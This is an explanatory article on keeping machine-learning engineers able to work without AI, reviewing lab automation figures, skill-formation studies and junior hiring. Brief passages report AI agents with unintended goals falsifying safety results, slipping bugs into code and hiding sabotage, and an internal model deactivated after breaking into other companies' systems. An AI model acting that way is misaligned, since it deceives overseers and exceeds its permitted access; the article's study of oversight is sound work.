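# Proposals to preserve a machine-learning workforce able to work without AI assistance

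## What the proposals would preserve, and for what purpose

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write much of the code and run a growing share of the experiments at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of proposals would keep enough people who can still build, repair and judge machine-learning systems without AI. They include reserved places for beginners, scheduled periods of work without AI, drills in rebuilding systems, written records of how the infrastructure works, and public money for university computing and doctorates. Most of them began in other fields, or in machine learning for other reasons.

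Unassisted work here means work that people do without generative AI but with ordinary software, documentation, search and colleagues. An engineer working unassisted can use a compiler and a debugger and ask a colleague for help, but can't use a chatbot or a coding agent (a program that writes, runs and corrects code by itself). An unassisted reserve is the group of people an organisation or country keeps able to work this way. Keeping such a reserve is compatible with heavy use of AI everywhere else.

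### The work, and how much of it AI does

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers first collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide the proportions. They write the training code, which feeds the data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch. They also write GPU kernels, short programs that tell graphics processors how to carry out the arithmetic. Small gains in the kernels' efficiency matter because one training job may occupy thousands of processors for weeks. When hardware fails during a job, or the measured error jumps for no obvious reason, someone has to decide whether to wait, restart or change a setting. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes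 this monitoring as a matter of heuristics and on-the-fly interventions. That makes it a good example of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. Research means choosing which experiments deserve the computing time, designing them to give informative results, and deciding whether to believe those results.

The figures for AI's share of this work come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic adds that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Alphabet said on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, according to Chan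 and colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US policy think tank Institute for Progress, quotes his statement.

These percentages are hard to compare because one is for merged code and the other is for new code. Neither shows how difficult the code was or who decided what it should do. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look fast, since it was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026).

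It is more useful to know how the share varies by kind of work. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company also gives an anecdote about fault-finding. After an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. In a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best attainable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring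 rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

People keep their advantage over AI longest in judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked various models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison is biased in the models' favour, because the sample included only moments where the human choice could be improved, and another copy of Claude did the scoring. As of March 2026, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI systems monitor and troubleshoot large training runs.

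Researchers mostly expect the share to keep rising. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 described a path from coding assistant to autonomous developer. One professor predicted that, near the end of that path, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". The interviewers invited 182 people and did some of the recruiting through papers on self-improving AI. The sample therefore leans towards people who already think about the question, and is weak evidence of what the field as a whole expects.

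### Who would need unassisted skill

One objection to preserving these skills is that programmers once wrote assembly language, the near-raw instructions of the processor, and few people mind that hardly any programmers could do so now. Chan and colleagues use the same comparison to suggest that AI might improve people's control over complicated software, as higher-level languages did. They also note that the comparison is imperfect, because compiler bugs are rare, whereas AI systems could introduce errors into research more often. How much effort should go into keeping the older skill depends on how far people can trust the tool that replaced it and on what they want the skill for. The proposals mention three purposes, which call for rather different people.

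The everyday purpose is supervision. People have to read AI-written code and AI-run experiments and notice what is wrong with them. This takes many people on every team, and the amount of work to review is growing faster than the number of reviewers. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace with what Claude generates, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, which is impressive but still leaves most of them uncaught. Deliberate sabotage would be worse than ordinary bugs. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents with unintended goals might falsify the results of safety experiments, slip bugs into code,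 or fail to report harmful behaviour in other AI systems. A reviewer who can only check such work by asking a similar model has not really checked it. Much of the case for these proposals depends on whether good reviewing requires the ability to do the work oneself, which is an open question.

Continuity is the ability to keep working when AI is unavailable or the laboratory no longer trusts it. Clymer and colleagues want developers to have an incident plan that restricts their AI agents and, if necessary, shuts them down. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, when it deactivated an internal model that had broken into other companies' systems. A developer would still need people to do the agents' work after a shutdown. They can be few and slow, but together they must know the laboratory's current systems thoroughly.

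Clymer and colleagues define a threshold that can be used to gauge how much work would stop without AI. They say AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" once a laboratory would lose more productivity by not using them than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Taken at face value, that means they would lose about three quarters of their output without AI, compared with about half if the laboratory lost half its staff. Neither source makes this rough calculation, which assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. On the same assumption, though, any uplift that more than doubles output meets the threshold.

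The argument that this workforce would keep work going is weaker for outages than for situations where AI models can't be trusted. A laboratory that loses access to its newest model can use an older one or rent a competitor's. But if the laboratory fears that models in general have learned to hide sabotage, those substitutes are suspect too, and it would have to rely on people working without AI.

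Outside checking needs government evaluators, auditors and academics whom the laboratories do not employ. Chan and colleagues point out that companies would collect most of the data on their own automation and could understate its extent for fear of regulation, so independent parties would have to corroborate the data. Relying on a developer's model to test that developer's claims would be circular. Independent checkers are scarce in at least one specialism, technical verification, which develops methods for proving to a distrustful party what a data centre is computing. Fist and colleagues put the number of people working on it at barely 50 worldwide, by an optimistic count.

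No single group of staff could serve all these purposes. The on-call engineer who could restart a laboratory's training cluster by hand is bound by confidentiality and paid by the company under examination, while the university evaluator is independent but has probably never kept a job running across ten thousand processors.

### What can go missing

The most immediate risk is to the skills of people who are already expert. Skill decay is the loss of an acquired ability through lack of practice, and there is some evidence of that lack of practice. One Anthropic employee said in the June post that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Two remarks that a company picked for a blog post can't establish that anyone's ability has declined, but they are consistent with a mechanism described by Chan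 and colleagues, in which researchers who do less hands-on work lose the ground-level understanding of systems and codebases that they need to identify errors.

The supply of new experts can fail even if current experts keep their skills. In Anthropic's account of a career there, new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees are given a goal and design the approach, for example finding out why a network slows under load. The most senior decide what the team should build. Claude now does much of the junior work and is taking on more senior work, while the company sees the human advantage in choosing problems and judging results. If people learn that judgement by doing junior work, a laboratory that stops giving them such work will lose experts without training replacements. Junior hiring has fallen. Anthropic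 has also surveyed its staff on whether a Claude model could fully replace a junior machine-learning researcher, which suggests that it expects that job to be replaced first.

The written record is the least discussed of these losses, and it might not be a loss at all. AI agents leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which Chan and colleagues count in automation's favour because they make AI work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. But logs are a poor substitute for a page explaining why the cluster is set up the way it is. Colleagues used to pass on much of that explanation in conversation, without writing it down. An Anthropic employee said office life had run on "a gift economy of small favors", in which people helped each other get scripts running, and regretted that asking Claude had replaced it.

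Each of the five proposals guards against only some of these losses. The matches below are inferred from how each proposal would work, not from trial results.

| Proposal | What it mainly protects | Purpose it serves best | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places for beginners, with preceptorship (supervised training on real work, in which an experienced employee answers for a few beginners) | Supply of new experts | Supervision, some years from now | Skill of today's seniors, unless teaching keeps them in practice |
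| Unassisted rotations (scheduled periods in which staff or trainees do real work without AI) | Skill of present staff and trainees | Supervision | Rare emergencies that ordinary work never throws up |
| Rebuilding drills (timed exercises in which a team restores, repairs or rebuilds a system without AI) | Skill of a small team, and knowledge of where the record has holes | Continuity | Everyone outside the team |
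| Written records of infrastructure | The written record | Continuity | Tacit knowledge |
| Public money for academic compute and doctorates | Supply of experts outside the companies | Outside checking | Experience with the largest training runs |

The public funding in the last row would make the workforce larger and more independent, but it would preserve unassisted skill only if the programme required it. A doctoral student with a public computing grant is as free to use a coding agent as anyone at Anthropic.

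### Oversight capacity and its measurement

Chan and colleagues define terms for what a laboratory could lose. An actor has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it includes the expertise to understand the process and the resources to control it, such as human labour and monitoring tools. Capacity can go unused, as when a company has able reviewers but skips the review to save money. Chan and colleagues are ultimately concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

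AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering behind new ones, can narrow or widen the gap. It frees researchers from routine work, giving them time they could spend on oversight, though Chan and colleagues remark that they may spend it making models more capable instead. It also gives companies a reason to employ fewer researchers, and it multiplies the code and experiments that need review.

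They propose 14 metrics for tracking this. None measures what a company's staff can do without AI, including the three they class as indicators of oversight capacity. The first is a test in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage research and the company counts how often its defences catch it. Those defences combine people and software, so better software could keep the score level while the people got worse. The second is a survey that can ask staff how helpful AI is for oversight tasks, but higher ratings might mean better tools or weaker reviewers. The third is the headcount, seniority and spread of performance of researchers. The suggested measures of performance are completed objectives, code commits, salaries and compute budgets, all of which now reflect what a person does with AI.

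Another metric comes closer to measuring unassisted skill, because it compares AI systems working alone, people working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. The paper uses the people working alone as a baseline for judging the AI. A laboratory could also give such tasks to a sample of its own engineers every year, without AI, to check whether their skills were declining. Chan and colleagues do not suggest this use, and they warn that human performance varies between participants and is hard to compare over time, so the sample would have to be fairly large. The time-tracking metric would at least measure practice, since it records how many hours researchers still spend writing and debugging code rather than prompting and reviewing.

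### How little policy addresses the workforce

The policy literature on automated AI research assigns a good deal to human experts but includes little about where they will come from. For example, the first of four recommendations in an April 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues is that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and assure their systems, even as those processes become automated. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. It recommends that developers "fully understand" the facts, not merely know them, and that they not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. To achieve this, it proposes inspecting training data, overseeing experimental code and other technical safeguards, but these are tools for people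 who already have that understanding. According to the paper, most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Producing an experienced engineer surely takes longer.

Fist and colleagues had sixteen more months of evidence when they published their 23 recommendations in August 2026. The recommendations range from chip export controls to pathogen surveillance, but none concerns preserving human research skill. The most closely related ones say that companies should disclose how their employment of research staff is changing and how often people review AI work. They also say that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI evaluation body, should grow to at least 184 staff with a budget of at least $84 million a year and place some of its people inside the laboratories, which would strengthen outside checking. The center should also write guidelines specifying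 required levels of human oversight. Apprenticeships appear as one benefit that a town might negotiate in return for hosting a data centre.

Neither the four recommendations of 2025 nor the 23 of 2026 call for an unassisted reserve. Chan and colleagues only list minimum levels of human involvement among the things policymakers may need to decide on. The omission matters most for the central idea in Fist and colleagues, that government should prepare to "pace" automated research. If the research crossed a danger threshold, incentives would shift computing power and talent from it to safety work, resilience and new applications. Their guidelines would include a plan for reallocating researchers, which presupposes that the laboratories will still employ enough of them and that they will still know how to do the work.

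## How unassisted skill forms and fades, and whether supervision needs it

A laboratory that pays to train beginners, or sets aside weeks for work without AI, assumes that engineers learn less when they learn with AI, that experts get worse when they stop practising, and that people with weaker unassisted skills are worse at supervising AI. Several randomised experiments have tested the assumption about learning, mostly over an hour or two. There is less evidence about experts, and the evidence about supervision comes mainly from indirect results and engineers' accounts of their own work.

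### Learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), working at Anthropic, tested how programmers learn an unfamiliar tool, as engineers often must on the job, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people, most of them freelance or professional developers, who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

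Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind Trio, reading Trio code and finding errors in it. People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The published figures differ slightly. The gap is 17% in the paper, while the averages in Anthropic's summary are 50% and 67% in the text, with about 65% for the unassisted group in the chart. By any of these figures, the loss is large for half an hour's work, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI completed it.

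The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The median participant without AI hit three errors during the exercises, compared with one for the median participant with AI. To fix some of those errors, participants had to learn what the quiz tested. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer sets up an operation but forgets to wait for it to run, and fixing that requires learning how Trio schedules its work. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from exploratory analysis that Shen and Tamkin had not registered in advance.

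Using AI did not always reduce learning. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped 24 of the participants who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
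| Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions and ended by delegating | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI and took no longer. If that result holds up, a laboratory could protect much of its engineers' learning by asking them to write their own code and use AI only for explanations, which would be less of a burden than a ban. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

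The trial also measured learning only minutes after it happened, in people who had no reason to use Trio again. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial does not settle whether an immediate quiz score predicts longer-term skill.

### Why other experiments disagree

A later experiment with programming students partly fills that gap, because it tested them again after two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students worked with AI and 26 without. Those with AI did much better on the coding tasks, averaging 89% against 69%, but remembered less of what they had done. The difference in retention was the same at the end of the session and 48 hours later, so the students with AI had learned less to begin with but forgot at the same rate. After two days, 41% of the students with AI couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

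Other students have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and they scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, although a few of them broke the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, again without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials with students in subjects from medicine to mathematics and found that AI raised scores on unassisted tests by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

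The results for programming alone are less encouraging. Three of those 14 trials involved coding. In one, 275 students in Munich learned no more Java with AI than without it. In another, children learning Python with AI did as well as a control group on an immediate test and perhaps slightly better a week later. In the third, the gains among German university students were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a moderate loss to a sizeable gain. Gains appeared only in the studies that let students use AI in the exam, where higher scores might reflect the AI's abilities rather than what students had learned.

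The average effect on students learning to program is therefore probably close to zero, weaker than the effect Shen and Tamkin found. Differences in time spent may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In the two-day experiment, students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so they had more practice. Employers are unlikely to let engineers study in the time that AI saves. But time can't explain the whole disagreement, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups took about equally long, although the people with AI spent less of that time coding.

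How people use AI explains more. In the essay experiment, 61% of the students who used AI had it explain things to them, and only 9% mainly had it do the writing. Those who delegated the writing handed in better essays that day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without AI. Engineers at one frontier laboratory are delegating more. Anthropic (2025) compared its engineers' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in February and August 2025. The agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, while the number of human messages per session fell by a third. The trials in which people delegated, which found losses, are therefore a better guide to learning at such a company than the average across all students.

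Engineers at Anthropic describe learning less about their systems and tools when they delegate work to AI. One explained that tracking down a hard bug by hand means reading documentation and code unrelated to the bug, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses that incidental learning. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and now asks AI how to use it.

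Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, describe what is lost as "productive struggle", a term from education. They draw on earlier research in which learners who first failed at an unfamiliar problem understood the later explanation better than those who got it at once. In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed eight South Korean students or recent graduates and six experienced engineers. They conclude that senior engineers now use AI for the small tasks that used to train beginners, and that students find it hard to avoid AI because its use has become normal in their classes. They recruited all 14 through their own networks, and the younger group had not yet started work, so the interviews are better evidence of how the loss might happen than of how common it is.

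AI may also teach experienced people more than beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Unlike beginners, senior lawyers can compare the AI's draft with what they would have written. If the same is true of engineers, it would make sense to let senior engineers use AI freely and restrict beginners, even though AI usually speeds up beginners the most.

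### What happens to experts who stop practising

Beginners who learn less and experts who lose skill need different remedies, and the experiments above provide little evidence about experts. The most concrete figures come from a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, published in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. According to Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, doctors who routinely used this help saw their detection rate fall by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, once they had to work without it.

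That is a serious decline in a skill that matters to patients, but the study was observational. It compared unassisted procedures from before and after the introduction of AI, and did not randomly assign doctors to use it. Other things could have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures each doctor did per day.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Someone used to a machine that points out growths may look less carefully when it is off. A few days' warning might correct that inattention, but a lost ability needs retraining, and only regular practice would prevent the loss. A company planning for an AI shutdown would therefore want to know which problem it faced.

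Spotting a growth on a screen is also a quick, mostly visual task that a doctor does many times a day, while diagnosing a failed training run can take days and depends on knowing how one particular system fits together. The colonoscopy figures make it plausible that experts can get worse after relying on AI, but a laboratory can't use them to estimate how fast its engineers would.

Engineers' own reports suggest that they lose some kinds of knowledge sooner than others. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said they used to recall details instantly in conversations with teammates but now had to ask AI. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code "very well". These accounts are consistent with people forgetting the details of particular tools and systems first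 and keeping their general programming ability for longer. That would be bad for continuity of operations, because restoring a laboratory's systems depends on those details.

People at the company disagreed about whether this matters. One engineer admitted to "for sure atrophying" but thought the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". This is reasonable for someone who learned to program before AI, but only if the skills come back fast enough. An engineer who needs a month to recover could still help with a slow return to manual work, but not with a same-day emergency. None of the studies described here tracked how long relearning takes. The argument also doesn't apply to people who never had the skill. A senior engineer in the same study said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by doing software engineering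 "the hard way". They thought that earlier in their career, it would have taken deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

These are impressions and not measurements. Employees answered under their own names, the interviewers took the first 53 people who responded, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The study is also more than a year old. When it was done, staff used Claude in about 60% of their work, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

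### The paradox of supervision

Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision." One employee worried much more about being unable to oversee AI on important work than about being unable to do the work alone. Some engineers respond by practising. One occasionally chooses to work without Claude on a problem it could easily solve, and says this "helps me keep myself sharp."

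A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior engineer might suggest. A reviewer needs experience to see why such a solution is a bad idea, and running the code may not reveal the danger.

Many engineers doubt that this experience has to come from working without AI. Reviewing might be a different job from programming, and people usually get better at a job by doing it. A reviewer has to state precisely what the code should do, design tests that would expose a failure, and know which mistakes a given model tends to make. Someone who spends a year writing code by hand gets little practice at the last of these. On this view, working without AI takes time away from learning the job that engineers will have. One Anthropic employee advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to concentrate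 on higher-level concepts. Another rejected the worry about getting rusty because it assumes that coding will someday return to what it was, which the employee doubted.

Some evidence from outside the company supports this view. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey that asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work such as directing AI agents. They said they were learning new skills with AI while writing down their own know-how as standards for it to follow. At Anthropic, one engineer said that being able to test ideas quickly had sped up their learning in some areas. However, people are poor judges of how much they have learned. Choudhuri also sees a large role for human judgement, because AI can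 supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

The best reply comes from an experiment on whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help.

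Students with the agent built a better page in less time but understood it much less well. They did about as well as the others at adding features. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: the agent gave students better code to start from, but they understood it too poorly to take full advantage of it.

The students had also taken a short quiz on web programming before they began. Among those with the agent, the quiz score predicted how well they understood the result, but not the quality of the first page, because the agent brought nearly everyone up to a high standard. This is reasonable evidence that traditional programming knowledge helps people understand AI-written code.

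Careful reviewing also helped. The seven students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, while the six who let changes through by typing the next request answered 62%. The careful reviewers had slightly better background knowledge, which may account for some of the difference. Their average was still below that of the students who had to write the code, which suggests that reviewing teaches people less than writing does. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had trained these students to review and they had less than an hour to get better at it.

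Background knowledge helped students add features later if they had used the chatbot, but not if they had used the agent. Experts who had let AI write the code struggled about as much as novices when they had to change it themselves. This is a problem for the proposals, because general skill may not be enough for an unassisted reserve. Its members would also have to work directly on the laboratory's current code, or they would be unfamiliar with it in an emergency.

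### Finding faults

Understanding code is only part of what a supervisor does. Balepur and colleagues asked the students what their code contained and how it would behave, but did not ask them to find the agent's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's quiz did include finding errors, but in Trio code that test designers had written for the purpose. Neither experiment measured whether people with more unassisted skill are better at finding faults in AI-written work, which is the evidence the case for unassisted skill most needs.

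A laboratory could test whether unassisted practice improves supervision by splitting a group of new engineers at random. Half would spend three months writing and repairing code without AI, while the other half reviewed AI-written code with AI's help. Everyone would then review the same set of AI-written changes, some with planted faults, including faults that an AI reviewer misses. The laboratory would record how many faults they found, how much correct code they rejected and how long they took. If the engineers trained as reviewers found as many of the faults that AI misses as the others did, the argument that unassisted practice prepares engineers for supervision would be much weaker.

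Whether supervision needs unassisted skill also depends on how good AI becomes at reviewing. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on AI-written code and concludes that models generate code reliably but are weak at detecting faults. It also cites data from development teams in which the time spent on code review rose by 441%. If people must do that much more reviewing and can't rely on AI for it, their own ability to find faults becomes more valuable. But models may not stay weak at detecting faults. The paper itself mentions that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos on the grounds that it could find and exploit security holes better than most people. A model can be excellent at finding security holes and still miss a design that doesn't do what its users need, so a single verdict on AI's ability to find faults is probably too simple.

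If AI became better than people at finding ordinary mistakes, most engineers would have little reason to practise working without it for the sake of everyday review. A laboratory would still need some unassisted skill if it had shut its models down or suspected them of hiding faults on purpose. The claim that unassisted skill is obsolete is therefore a much stronger argument against AI-free practice for every engineer than against keeping a small group who can work without AI.

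### Applying this to machine learning

None of these experiments involved machine-learning research. Participants learned a Python package, built a small web page or wrote an essay, using models much weaker than those frontier laboratories use now. Machine-learning engineers often have to learn unfamiliar software, so Shen and Tamkin's result probably applies to that part of the job. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because using an agent requires less thought, and the tic-tac-toe experiment suggests the same.

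Learning from errors may carry over less well. A programmer who misuses Trio often gets an error message within seconds. In machine learning, a training job with mislabelled data or a wrongly scaled adjustment can finish without crashing and produce a somewhat worse model. Beginners get slower and vaguer feedback from such mistakes, and at full scale each one may waste a great deal of computing time. Practising on small models wastes less of it, but doesn't reproduce the hardware failures and coordination problems of a job that runs on thousands of processors. People may therefore learn less per hour from working without AI in machine learning than they did in these experiments, unless an experienced colleague explains what went wrong.

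One-hour trials are even less able to measure the judgement that senior researchers use to choose experiments, which takes years to develop. Shen and Tamkin recommend following developers for longer and inside real companies. Until someone does that, the belief that beginners need unassisted work to acquire research judgement is an extrapolation from shorter and simpler tasks. It is a sensible extrapolation, because delegation is consistently associated with poor learning, but a laboratory could reasonably want more evidence before reorganising several years of training around it.

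Laboratories won't get that evidence from the records they already keep. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale, but it points out that data on AI use show how people apply the skills they have far more readily than whether they are forming new ones. The paper calls this the stock–formation gap. In Anthropic's figures for August 2025, for example, building new features accounted for 55% of Claude Code use on the team that does the first and largest stage of training Claude, and much of that was running extra experiments. The figure shows that the team was getting more done, but not whether a person who joined that year could have run the same experiments alone.

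Anthropic responded to its staff study by promising to look at professional development, good practice for working with AI, and possible retraining. It did not mention regular tests or scheduled practice without AI. The laboratory could start modestly, for example by giving new engineers a short unassisted quiz after they learn each internal tool and repeating it a year later. It would have to supervise the quiz properly, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

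## Reserving places for beginners

A laboratory can't train new engineers if it has stopped hiring them. The most direct remedy is to keep places for juniors, meaning technical employees with little or no professional experience, even when AI could do their work more cheaply. Employers can do this by choice, or governments can require it. Two senior engineers have set out a voluntary version for software engineering. Several governments have imposed quotas on employers in general to reduce youth unemployment.

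### How far junior hiring has fallen

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) draws on nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. It compares advertisements for software developers that asked for three or fewer years of experience with those that asked for four or more, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Over the following 12 months, junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones, mainly at larger employers. Employers also began to ask for more experience under the same job titles, which put some nominally entry-level jobs out of new graduates' reach.

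Hiring of beginners has fallen much further at the largest technology companies, and the decline began earlier. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn, found that 12 of these companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other beginners than in 2019, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). Shibu's *AI Is Taking Over Entry-Level Tech Jobs*, citing the previous edition of SignalFire's report, shows that hiring had already fallen by more than half between 2019 and 2024. Most of the decline therefore came before coding agents were in wide use.

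The best figures for a frontier laboratory come from Anthropic's personnel records. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that juniors make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Juniors' share fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff between early 2025 and mid-2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Job advertisements for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025.

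These percentages are for a company that tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. That implies about 2.75 times as many technical employees as a year earlier. Even if juniors had still been 21% of them at the start of that year, their number would have grown about 1.8 times. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that Anthropic employs more juniors than it used to. The danger is that junior hiring could fall when growth slows. If the company made only as many technical hires as in early 2025, with juniors at 9% of them, it would hire a third as many juniors as it did then.

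The statistics also use different definitions of a beginner. Westby and colleagues go by the experience required in a job advertisement, SignalFire by how recently someone graduated, and Anthropic by job level. Others go by age. Quartz's *Gen Z workers laid off at tech companies in big numbers* cites data from Pave, which collects pay records, showing that the share of staff aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies fell from 15.0% in January 2023 to 6.7% in July 2025. Much of that fall could have happened without any dismissals, because someone who was 24 in January 2023 was 26 or 27 by July 2025. A law that reserved places for beginners would need one of these definitions, and the choice would affect how easily a company could get round the law.

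### Whether AI is the cause

If companies stopped hiring juniors because borrowing had become expensive, they will probably start again when interest rates fall, and nobody needs to reserve places. But they won't start again on their own if they stopped because AI does the work.

The main rival explanation is the end of the very low interest rates of 2020 to 2022. Technology companies hired too many people in those years and then cut back, which SignalFire considers a major cause of the decline, according to Dataconomy. This explanation also fits the timing of the fall that Westby and colleagues measured, which appeared almost as soon as ChatGPT did, when the chatbot was mediocre at programming and few companies could have reorganised their teams around it. Westby and colleagues reply that employers can rewrite an advertisement much faster than they can reorganise a team. They found no similar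 fall for junior mechanical engineers, which rules out a slump affecting all young engineers but not one confined to the technology industry. They also found that junior software developers fared worse than juniors in other computing jobs, where AI was less able to do the work. The rival explanation accounts less easily for this difference.

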